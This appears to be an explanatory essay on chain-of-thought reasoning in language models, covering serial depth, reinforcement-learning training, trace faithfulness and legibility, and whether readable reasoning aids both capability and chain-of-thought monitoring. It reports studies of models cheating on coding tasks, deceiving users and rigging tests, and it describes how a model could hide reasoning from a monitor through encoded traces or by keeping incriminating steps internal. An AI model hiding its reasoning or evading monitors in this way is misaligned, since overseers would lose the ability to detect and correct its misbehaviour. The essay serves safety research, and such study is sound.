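# Readable reasoning as a capability advantage, and what it means for monitoring AI models

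## How language models reason in written steps

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate working before answering. Researchers call this working a *reasoning trace* or *chain of thought* (CoT). It usually reads like a person's notes on a problem, with perhaps a plan, some arithmetic, a doubt and a second attempt. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, credits written reasoning with most of the progress in AI reasoning over the next two years.

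People can also read the trace, and developers use it to watch for misbehaviour. If a model can find and correct a mistake in the text and continue from there, or if a developer can train it on the corrected text, then readable reasoning has a performance benefit that reasoning in internal vectors (*latent reasoning*) might lack. Developers would then have a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to keep the trace readable. The strength of the commercial reason depends first on what role the text plays in the computation.

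### One forward pass

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and a sampling step picks one.

Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which an embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position draws in information from itself and the positions before it, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps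 add their result to the vector already at that position. After the last layer, an output step converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. One trip through the stack is called a *forward pass*. The *internal vector* at a position is whatever the model has computed there so far, and people cannot read it directly.

The designer fixes the number of layers before training, and a hard question gets no more of them than an easy one. Two open models in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family have 28 and 64 layers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 (Kurtulush, 2026, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*). Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so a pass does a lot of work in parallel, but an operation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer. In a model with L layers, information can travel at most L steps in one pass (He, Fan and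 colleagues, 2026, *Ceiling of a Task*). A longer prompt adds more parallel computation but no more depth. This limit is called *serial depth*, the number of computations, each depending on the last, that a model can do before it must write something down.

### A sum with and without working

Suppose a prompt assigns a number to each of four words and asks for their sum: *table* is 34, *cloud* is −58, *horse* is 71 and *green* is 16. To answer immediately, the model must look up all four values and combine them in the pass that produces the first token of the answer. If it can write out its working, it can write the running totals 34, −24, 47 and 63, and each total after the first requires only one lookup and one addition. By the last step, 47 is already in the text, so the model reads it as input at the first layer and has every layer available to look up 16 and add it.

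Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this kind of test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to find the longest sum that each model got right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 670 billion parameters, failed at four steps when it answered directly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same base, managed more than 100 steps, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the process to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets completely. In each interval they can read the board and add one word. In symbols, if S<sub>k</sub> is the text after k rounds and M is the model, then

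S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>),

where ⊕ means "append". Nothing passes from one round to the next except the text. In practice, software does keep the internal vectors of earlier tokens in a store known as the KV cache, but only to save time, since the model could recompute all of them from the tokens. A later position can consult those stored vectors, though only those from layers below the one it is computing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, make the point in terms of direction: information moves up the stack and forward along the text, and the only way back down from a late layer to an early one is through a written token. Any long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace at some point.

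The sum is an imperfect demonstration of this, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, because addition does not have to be serial. One part of the network could add the first two numbers while another adds the second two, and a later layer could add the results. DeepSeek-V3's failure at four steps therefore reflects its training rather than a hard limit of its architecture.

He and colleagues used a stricter task. They trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, to work out the net effect of a series of rearrangements of five objects. There were 60 possible answers, so a random guess had a 1 in 60 chance of being right. Models that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement solved series of every length tested, from 8 to 128 rearrangements. When the experimenters erased the written results and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models that had learned the task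 without writing intermediate results did well only on series short enough to track in one pass through the network, and adding layers let them handle longer series before accuracy collapsed.

Theory supports the result. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a logic circuit of T gates can solve. Without those tokens, a transformer of fixed depth and precision can solve only what a very shallow parallel circuit can. These proofs concern inputs that grow without limit. Kurtulush calculated that a related theorem would begin to constrain the 28-layer Qwen model only at a prompt of about 10 to the power 10<sup>34.4</sup> tokens, so at ordinary lengths the evidence has to come from measurement.

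Kurtulush tested three models on benchmark questions under two conditions. The first capped output, at 32 tokens for most benchmarks, which left no room for written reasoning. The second allowed up to 2,048 tokens. The largest model, Qwen 2.5 32B, scored as follows.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in several steps | 39.9% | 93.8% |
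| MATH | Competition mathematics | 31.9% | 87.3% |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 62.2% | 85.4% |
| MMLU | Knowledge across 57 subjects | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 94.5% | 95.2% |

Across all three models, the gain from writing out steps was between 54 and 68 percentage points in mathematics and between zero and 4.6 on the two mainly factual benchmarks. Kurtulush warns that some of the high scores without written steps may come from models having seen the questions in training. Results in programming were mixed, and the smallest model's score fell by 28.7 points when it wrote out its steps. Writing therefore helps on tasks with a long chain of dependent steps, but not on every task. When a model can do the whole task in one pass, it has little need to write down reasoning that a reader could inspect.

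Researchers can estimate how much serial computation fits into one pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, break the network down into elementary operations and find the longest chain of them between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, their upper bounds range from 4,490 operations in the smallest to 11,662 in the largest. Text length accounts for at most 340 of those 11,662. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, used a close variant of the measure and found that opaque serial depth in open models closely follows the number of layers and has risen slowly in recent years. By their definition, a model that reasons in text has the same depth over a whole trace, however long, as in a single pass. Developers have obtained more serial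 computation mainly by letting models write more.

### How developers train models to reason

Written reasoning started as a prompting technique. In 2021 researchers had models write intermediate results to a "scratchpad", and in 2022 others found that a few worked examples in the prompt, or just the phrase "Let's think step by step", improved answers to reasoning questions. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as a specialised extension of that pattern. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to change o1's weights so that it became better at using its reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved an average of 74% of the 2024 problems on AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

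OpenAI's announcement gave few details of the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains the training in detail and is a good guide to how it works. The training combines two procedures.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer collects prompts with good responses, which may include written reasoning steps, and adjusts the model's weights to make each token of a response more probable given the text before it. The model learns to imitate these responses, so the developer needs good ones to begin with.

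*Outcome-reward reinforcement learning* needs only a way to check the final answer. The model makes many attempts at the same problem. Each complete attempt, working and answer together, is a *rollout*, and because the model samples its tokens at random from the probabilities it computes, the attempts differ. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question. A program compared each answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases, and gave a reward; there was a further reward for putting the working between the right markers. Training then makes successful rollouts more probable and unsuccessful ones less so. The size of the push is the *advantage*, which for rollout i with reward r<sub>i</sub> is

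A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Ignoring the format reward, each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

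A rollout has a single advantage, which applies to every token in it. Training therefore reinforces a mistake in a successful rollout as much as the step that corrected it. Working out which steps helped is a separate problem, called *credit assignment*.

DeepSeek first applied this procedure alone, with no supervised fine-tuning, to a base model. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 training steps. Its responses grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had supplied examples of either. But its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore began with thousands of examples of reasoning written in a conversational style, followed by reinforcement learning, a round of supervised fine-tuning, and more reinforcement learning.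 The fine-tuning round used about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). These samples combined non-reasoning material with the model's own best responses.

In the pure form of outcome-reward training, only the final answer is graded. Korbak and colleagues observe that the only pressure on the trace is then to help produce a right answer, much like the pressure on the internal vectors. Sheffield and colleagues stress a technical difference between the two. Training adjusts internal vectors by *backpropagation*, which calculates how a tiny change in each number would have altered the result and passes that information back through the layers. This signal cannot pass back through the choice of a token, because that choice is all-or-nothing. Training can make a whole sequence of words more or less likely, but it cannot shift a word slightly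 towards a more useful quantity that no word expresses.

### Starting a model from text it did not write

The next pass depends only on the tokens so far, regardless of where they came from. This allows *prefill*, in which someone else writes the beginning of the model's response and the model continues from there. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the developer starts the reply with "Hello, my name is", and the model continues with "Claude" and an offer of help. A person or a program can use the same method on a reasoning trace, inserting a step, removing one or replacing the whole trace before the model continues.

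He and colleagues did this with open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They let each model write its trace for a set of mathematics problems, replaced the trace with something that carried none of its content, and sampled the answer from there. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues instead planted wrong sums in the earlier turns of a conversation. Models that answered without reasoning made more mistakes in later turns, while Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed about as accurate.

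Some developers don't let customers do this. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* ruled out prefill in "extended thinking", the mode in which Claude writes a reasoning trace. Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept prefill in any mode, according to a 2026 changelog from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*. Outside researchers who want to edit traces therefore tend to work with models whose weights they can download.

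### Monitoring the trace

A *CoT monitor* is an automated system, typically another language model, that reads the trace and other relevant information, such as the model's actions, and flags what looks suspicious. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case for closer review. The monitor can be less capable than the model it watches. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to catch the stronger o3-mini cheating on programming tasks. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) also describes catching models deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. OpenAI chose to show o1's users a summary instead of the raw trace, so a monitor outside the company would have only the summary to read. Inside the company, OpenAI has run a monitor on tens of millions of coding sessions over five months, according to IT Brief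 Australia. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none outside testing reached the highest level. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many cases both the employees and the monitor missed.

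## What "legible" means, and to whom

A reasoning trace is *legible* to a reader who can follow it and say what each step does. Legibility therefore depends on whether the reader is a person, another model acting as a monitor, or the model that wrote the trace. Researchers measure legibility for different readers. Some ask people whether they can interpret a trace, some have a strong language model look for meaningless text, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tests how much a weaker model can get from it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares published evaluations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and finds that the three companies define legibility differently.

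"Legible" here means legible to people. Legibility is easy to confuse with faithfulness, monitorability and controllability. For each of these four properties, the table gives an invented case where only that property holds.

| Property | Question | Case where only this property holds |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Can the reader follow the trace and say what each step does? | A model copies its answer from a hint in the prompt, then writes a clear derivation that omits the hint. It ignores instructions about how to write its trace. |
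| Faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the computation that produced the answer? | A model records every intermediate result it uses, but in a code that it picked up in training. Nobody else has the key, and the model cannot drop the code on request. |
| Monitorability | Can a monitor tell whether the model is doing a particular thing? | A model's trace breaks into random characters whenever it cheats, and at no other time. It cannot stop this when told to. |
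| Controllability | Can the model shape its trace when told to? | A model told to write only dots does so, and solves the problem in its internal vectors. |

Faithfulness is hard to establish because nobody can read a model's computation directly and compare it with the text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as faithful only if the model's internal vectors encode what the step says and this encoding helps cause the output. Davies and Bearman describe three ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and write a justification afterwards. It may need the extra passes that writing gives it, while the words don't reflect what those passes compute. Or it may hide information in its choice or order of words (*steganography*). No single test catches all three, so researchers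 use several. They plant a hint and check whether the trace mentions it, damage the trace and check whether accuracy falls, or reword the trace and check whether the answer gets worse.

Controllability matters to a monitor mainly because a model that can shape its trace could leave out evidence of misbehaviour. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* measures it by asking models, for example, to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed only 5% of the time. Davies and Bearman point out that a model with this ability won't necessarily use it to mislead anyone, though it probably needs the ability before it can hide its reasoning deliberately.

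### Legible to a person

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score traces from 0 to 4 on legibility, meaning whether the person who asked the question could follow them unaided. A separate score measures *coverage*, or whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer. A confused argument can get full marks for legibility, and neither score measures faithfulness. The researchers graded only correct answers to difficult problems, where the model probably needed to write its reasoning down. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage.

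The scoring guide includes some awkward examples, all answering a question about the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. The bare line "sqrt(3^2+4^2) = sqrt(9+16) = sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility and 3 for coverage, because it never mentions Pythagoras's theorem. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 and 2. Terse writing therefore loses little if it drops only filler words, and more if it also drops a step. Both lines get the same legibility score, so only the coverage score reflects the missing step.

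If the question was in English, a complete explanation in German gets 4 for coverage but 0 for legibility, even though a German speaker could follow every word. Emmons and colleagues chose this strict rule because a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language, and they accept that it will wrongly penalise some responses, such as translations. How much the German hinders a monitor depends on how well that monitor reads German. Emmons and colleagues regard their human-centred scores as a lower bound on monitorability in general, since an AI monitor might understand text that a person cannot.

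### Legible to another model

That lower bound holds only if the AI monitor judges at least as well as the person, and in a study by Li, Ma and colleagues it did not. They had DeepSeek-14B, a small reasoning model, analyse computer code for security flaws, and asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. It matched the human grade 42% of the time, compared with 53% for a baseline that graded every analysis as correct. It did somewhat better at separating correct analyses from all the others, but not significantly better than the baseline. Across analyses from three models, the jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

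The jury unanimously accepted one of those analyses, which claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program set aside too little memory and then write past the end of it. The overflow cannot happen in that way, because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. Two human graders with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, and neither agreed much with the jury. The jury was judging technical correctness, so its failure is weak evidence of how well such a jury would spot a plainly stated plan to cheat.

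Roytburg and colleagues measured whether a weaker model can use the trace at all. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They then gave the opening part of each trace to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and asked them to finish the problem. *Transfer utility* is the small models' average accuracy across openings ranging from 2% to 100% of the trace. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that all 12 models had solved.

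More accurate models tended to write traces that were less useful to the small models, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and came eleventh for transfer utility. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which was among the four most accurate and came first. Short traces often did poorly. Gemma 3 12B wrote an average of 686 tokens and came seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 and came second. But length was not the main reason for the correlation, which barely changed when the researchers controlled for it. A more likely reason is that strong models can skip steps that weaker readers need. Transfer utility also partly predicted how well weak monitors could check traces in mathematics and logic, but it was a weaker predictor for questions that depended on facts.

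### Legible to the model that wrote it

Levy and colleagues, who compared a reasoning model to a person at a whiteboard with no memory, argue that the writing only has to make sense to the model that will use it. They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones:

C<sub>n</sub> = C<sub>0</sub>C<sub>n−1</sub> + C<sub>1</sub>C<sub>n−2</sub> + … + C<sub>n−1</sub>C<sub>0</sub>, starting from C<sub>0</sub> = 1.

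So 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. Suppose a program adds 10 to every number before writing it down. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step it subtracts 10 from the earlier entries, does the calculation, and adds 10 to the result. At the end it subtracts 10 from 52 and correctly reports 42.

This record is fully legible to the program and, once decoded, faithful about its intermediate results. A person would see ordinary numbers and misunderstand them, and a grader looking for gibberish might find nothing wrong. Anyone with a few examples could break this code, but a model could in principle use a code spread across many words, so that a phrase like "I need to reconsider this approach" meant something else.

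Models probably use words in their ordinary senses because they first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Levy and colleagues suggest that an elaborate code might take extra computation, which this early training discourages. Korbak and colleagues call the tendency a "natural language prior" and think it is strong in current models. But outcome-reward training does nothing directly to maintain it, and Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has already published plain-language "translations" alongside some of its agents' traces.

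### Which steps change the outcome

A reader can understand every step of an argument without knowing which ones made the difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, show two steps from one attempt at a geometry problem. In one, the model writes that it may have set up the problem incorrectly and will check, which made no difference to its chance of reaching its eventual answer. In the other, it writes that the coordinates of point A may be wrong, and this check uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

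The researchers measured these effects by restarting the model from each paragraph break in a trace. They sampled 50 continuations from each break and counted how many reached the answer that the model had originally given. If V is the proportion before a step and Q is the proportion after it, the step's advantage is

A = Q − V.

DeepSeek's training method gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whereas here each step has its own. The researchers called a step *consequential* if they were at least 95% confident that it had moved the proportion by more than 0.1, up or down. Their traces came from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered 180 mathematics problems ten times each, mostly with thinking mode switched off. Only 1.8% of the smallest model's steps were consequential on the main test set.

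Four language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, served as judges and tried to pick out those steps from the text. The researchers scored them from 0 to 1 on how well they ranked the few consequential steps above the rest. Guessing would score about 0.02. A perfect judge would score only about 0.6, because 50 samples give a noisy estimate of each step's effect. The best judge scored about a ninth of that. Training the judges on measured examples helped more on responses that ended in a wrong answer, where they reached 0.28 to 0.30, than on those that ended in a right one, where they reached at most 0.10.

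Readers were better at identifying the consequential steps when the answer was wrong, which is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to correct reasoning. Part of this success may be trivial, though, because the consequential step in a wrong response is often just the line that states the answer. A step with no advantage, meaning one that doesn't change the model's chance of success, may also be essential. If a model gets a sub-calculation right every time it restarts, writing the result down doesn't change that chance, even though the answer depends on the result. The study is therefore stronger evidence that readers misjudge a step's importance than that the text has no effect on the answer. All the readers were language models, and people might do better or worse.

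### Text written after the answer is settled

Some of the text does appear to have no effect on the answer. Du and colleagues gave the smallest Qwen3 model, with thinking mode on, 100 questions about who was at fault in a dispute. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15% did. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but the hint had usually fixed the answer before the reasoning began.

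Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's output step to internal vectors from earlier layers to see which token those vectors favour. They treated the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had yet appeared in the text. Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, the two matched at an average of 61.9% of steps. The researchers sorted the mismatches into overlapping types, and 58.0% of the 168,302 detections were of steps where the internal commitment barely changed, so the model had apparently already settled on its answer and was still writing.

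They then replaced steps that showed only this pattern, which changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Stopping the model at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than stopping it at a random step, which is hard to explain if the model still needed the text that followed. Three language models that were given only the traces labeled 82% of the cases they inspected as something else, so the problem is hard to detect from the traces alone.

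The 61.9% figure measures timing, so it does not mean that 38% of steps are false. A careful derivation that gives its answer on the last line will not match the internal measurement at any step after the model has begun to favour that answer.

How closely a trace tracks the model's internal state seems to depend heavily on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, small classifiers that read internal vectors, to predict the final answer partway through a trace. They also asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answer the text had indicated so far, and compared how quickly the two methods improved as the trace went on. A gap of zero means the text became informative at the same rate as the internal vectors. For DeepSeek-R1 the gap was 0.417 on MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level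 science questions. GPT-OSS-120B had gaps of 0.435 and 0.227, so its traces lagged even on the harder set. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost entirely in responses where the probes found a large shift in the favoured answer, so these parts of the text, at least, seem to reflect real internal changes.

In a contrary result from Li, Yang and colleagues, writing out reasoning improved accuracy most on the benchmarks where the timing matched worst, with a correlation of −0.42. But the correlation depends heavily on a single planning benchmark, and a rank-based version was not statistically significant. I would not treat it as evidence against the much clearer split by difficulty.

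### Whether the reasoning is in the text at all

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, concludes more broadly from findings of this kind that researchers should by default look for reasoning in a model's internal vectors and treat the written trace as a "partial interface". Written reasoning might help because of what the words say, or because it gives the model more computation whatever the words say. Alternatively, the reasoning might mainly happen in a sequence of internal vectors that the text reports only in part. Wang finds some support for each explanation. On some tasks, models keep much of the benefit when meaningless filler replaces the written steps, which suggests that extra computation matters. But extra computation alone does not explain why researchers can sometimes tell from the internal vectors whether an answer will be right before the text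 reveals it, or why adjusting a few internal features can improve reasoning. Wang's conclusion is provisional because many of the experiments changed the text, the internal vectors and the amount of computation together.

The best reply is that serial depth is limited, so although the work within one pass is internal, a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the text. Korbak and colleagues build on this with what they call the externalized reasoning property: on hard enough tasks, transformers must use the trace as working memory, and people can understand it by default. This fits well with DeepSeek-R1's tiny gap on hard science questions and with the collapse in accuracy when He and colleagues replaced whole traces.

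The architecture supports only the claim about working memory. Whether people can understand the contents depends on training, and a trace could be indispensable and still mislead them, as the shifted Catalan numbers show. Korbak and colleagues accept this, and add that a model could write down harmless parts of its reasoning and keep the incriminating parts internal. Wang accepts that the text matters more when a task forces a model to write explicit intermediate steps, and would reconsider if experiments with equal computation repeatedly showed that changing the text affects answers more than changing the internal vectors does. They still disagree largely about how many tasks are hard enough to force reasoning into the text, and that number will shrink if models can do more in a single pass.

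### What a corrector needs and what a monitor needs

Readable reasoning can improve performance only if the model making the corrections can read the trace and changing the text can change the answer. People don't need to understand the trace. If the Catalan program wrote 25 where it should have written 24, it could find the mistake, replace the number and reach the right result, even if a person reading the trace would have accepted either number. If a person or a different model makes the corrections, the trace must be legible to them too, which is closer to what a monitor needs. However clear the text is, correcting it would achieve little if the model wrote it after settling on its answer.

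A monitor must be able to read the trace, and the trace must contain evidence of the behaviour the monitor is looking for. One plain sentence about rigging a test may be enough to raise an alarm, so the monitor does not need a complete account of the computation. But a trace could contain every number the model needs to correct its work and still omit that sentence.

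## The argument that readable reasoning makes models more capable

The idea that a model could use its own trace to become more capable comes from a reader's comment on Rauno Arike's blog post *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*. Arike published it on 7 November 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many AI safety researchers use. The post collects six arguments that AI companies will switch within a few years to models that reason in *neuralese*, meaning long chains of internal computation that people can't read, and seven arguments that they won't.

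Arike's threshold for neuralese is more than 10,000 large operations in sequence, such as matrix multiplications, without the information passing through text or some other form that people understand. Qwen3-235B, the deepest open transformer of 2025 that Arike knew of, does 470 in a forward pass, so ordinary models are nowhere near it. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues' larger figures for Gemma 3 count much smaller operations.)

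Arike had already listed the business and safety value of readable reasoning. The reader suggested that developers might also be able to use the trace to make a model more capable, as well as to keep it safe. That would matter because Arike doubts that companies would keep readable traces for long on safety grounds alone if neuralese models turned out to be much more capable.

### Edit, continue and train

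The reader's proposal is easiest to follow with the sum from earlier, 34 − 58 + 71 + 16. The correct running totals are 34, −24, 47 and 63. Suppose a model writes 34, −24, 45 and 61. The procedure would go like this:

1. The model reads its trace. If the answer was wrong, it asks what the root cause was. If the answer was right, it asks how it could have got there faster. Here it notices that −24 + 71 is 47.
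2. It edits the trace by inserting a reflection after the 45, such as "Ah, I made a mistake", and the correct total.
3. It drops everything after that point and continues from the edited text, as with prefill. It now writes 63.
4. The developer trains the model on the altered trace, but only if the result improved.

The reader left the last step open and said there were many ways to do it. One choice is how to measure improvement. A single better continuation might be luck, so a careful developer would sample many continuations with and without the reflection, much as Du and colleagues did to measure the effect of individual steps. If 10 of 50 continuations succeed without the reflection and 35 of 50 succeed with it, the reflection has raised the success rate from 20% to 70%. If the answer was already right, improvement would have to be measured differently, such as by whether the model reaches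 the answer in fewer tokens.

Another choice is which text to train on. A trace that contains both the mistake and the correction could teach a model to notice mistakes, while one with the mistake removed could teach it to avoid them. The model could also stop after the third step and use the better answer, with no change to its weights.

The reader expected some of the details to be wrong but thought that something like the procedure was "not entirely unlikely".

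### The six premises

The comment is informal, but for it to tell us anything about future architectures and monitoring, six things need to be true:

1. A model can find faults in its readable reasoning.
2. Training on repaired reasoning adds something that outcome reward alone does not.
3. The gain needs a trace that is legible to the model.
4. A model cannot repair latent reasoning as well as it can repair text.
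5. The difference outweighs what latent reasoning offers, and developers act on it.
6. A trace that is good for repair is also legible and informative to a monitor.

If the first five hold, developers are less likely to adopt latent-reasoning architectures. If the sixth also holds, monitoring benefits from a choice developers made for performance.

The reader was too confident in thinking that a model could "obviously" examine a legible trace in this way. In Du and colleagues' experiments, language models were poor at picking out the steps that had changed the outcome, although they did better when the answer was wrong. Frequent misdiagnosis would not refute premise 1, because the procedure discards edits that don't help. A model that misjudges nine mistakes out of ten could still collect some useful corrections, though it would waste a lot of computation. The premise fails if the edits a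 model chooses after reading its trace work no better than edits in random places, or no better than using the same computation for fresh attempts.

The discarding step also requires some way to check the answer, such as the known solutions a developer has when training on mathematics problems. A user with a new question usually has no way to check, so the model has to judge for itself whether its revision is an improvement.

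For premise 2, the reader contrasted reflective edits with "dumb" policy gradient updates. With DeepSeek's training method, which is a policy gradient method, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 attempts would contain at least one success only about 1.6% of the time. If a reflection in the right place raised the success rate to one in ten, 16 continuations would give the developer at least one correct trace to train on about 81% of the time.

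But outcome reward may teach much of this anyway. DeepSeek's R1-Zero began to check its work and try other approaches without any examples, so a developer who inserts "Ah, I made a mistake" may be adding a habit the model would have learned on its own. A fair test would train two copies of a model with the same total computation, one on outcome reward alone and the other on outcome reward and repaired traces. If the two were equally accurate, premise 2 would be false.

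Repaired traces might also improve a model for reasons unrelated to their content. Inserted text gives the model extra forward passes, and keeping only the successful continuations would select good training data even if the inserted text were filler. A developer could test premise 3 by replacing the reflections with meaningless text of the same length and keeping everything else the same. If the model still improved as much, legibility would not be the cause. Even if the premise is true, it concerns only the model's ability to read the trace.

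### Whether a latent reasoner could do the same

Arike agreed that the argument belonged on the list but challenged premise 4. If reflecting on one's reasoning is useful, Arike expected models that reason in neuralese to eventually develop ways to do it too. Arike pointed to Anthropic's research on introspection in existing models as a possible early sign of this, but conceded that deep reflection on internal vectors might be much harder to develop than reflection on text.

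That concession helps the case for readable reasoning in the short term. Models are trained on many examples of people criticising and correcting one another, but nothing comparable exists for internal vectors. After noticing a fault, a latent reasoner would also have to change the faulty vector without damaging whatever else it encoded, and then continue reasoning. But if the advantage lasts only until latent reasoners learn to do this, it gives developers a reason to delay a switch, not necessarily to rule it out. Premise 4 would be false if a latent reasoner gained as much from revising its internal reasoning as a comparable model gained from revising text.

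A separate exchange under the post raises a problem that may be bigger. Another commenter argued that fully recurrent models, which feed their internal vectors from one step into the next, get better credit assignment during training. Backpropagation can pass through a chain of vectors but not through written tokens, so training could adjust a faulty step directly, and the model might not need to find its own mistake. The reader's procedure would then address a weakness that recurrent models have less of, which would count against premise 4 even if those models never learned to introspect.

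Arike called this an important point the post had missed. Arike replied that simple heuristics might greatly improve credit assignment for transformers too, but that updates to a recurrent model would still be more precise. In practice, recurrent models lose some of that precision because backpropagation through long chains is unstable and takes a lot of computation. One method Arike describes passes the signal back through only the last few steps, so an error near the beginning of a long chain of reasoning would get no direct correction.

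### From an advantage to a design decision

Premise 5 makes claims about both the size of the advantage and what companies will do. A commenter predicted that every AI company would use neuralese once it gave meaningfully better capabilities and its immediate behavioural problems were under control, and Arike agreed. On that view, the reader's argument can succeed only by changing which design performs better. The clearest refutation would be for a leading developer to accept less readable reasoning in return for better performance. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described something close to this, a technique that improved OpenAI's Astra model but made it reveal less of its thinking.

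Developers may not have to choose between readable text and latent reasoning. A model could do much more computation between one word and the next and still write a trace that it could review and edit. Developers would then have a performance reason to keep some text, but no reason to avoid latent reasoning. The argument favors readable architectures over latent ones only if the text contains most of the reasoning that needs correcting, so that moving more of it into internal vectors would hurt performance.

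Premise 6 would fail if training on repaired traces improved a model's answers but made a monitor worse at detecting misbehaviour. A developer could test this by giving the same monitor traces from before and after the training, on tasks where the developer already knows which attempts involved cheating. Repaired traces are model-generated, and Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that training on model-generated data can increase CoT controllability. This gives some reason to doubt premise 6 but does not refute it, because they regard controllability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability. The result also puts premises 2 and 6 in tension, because the more a developer gains from training on repaired traces, the more of them the developer will want to use.

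### Benefits for users and researchers

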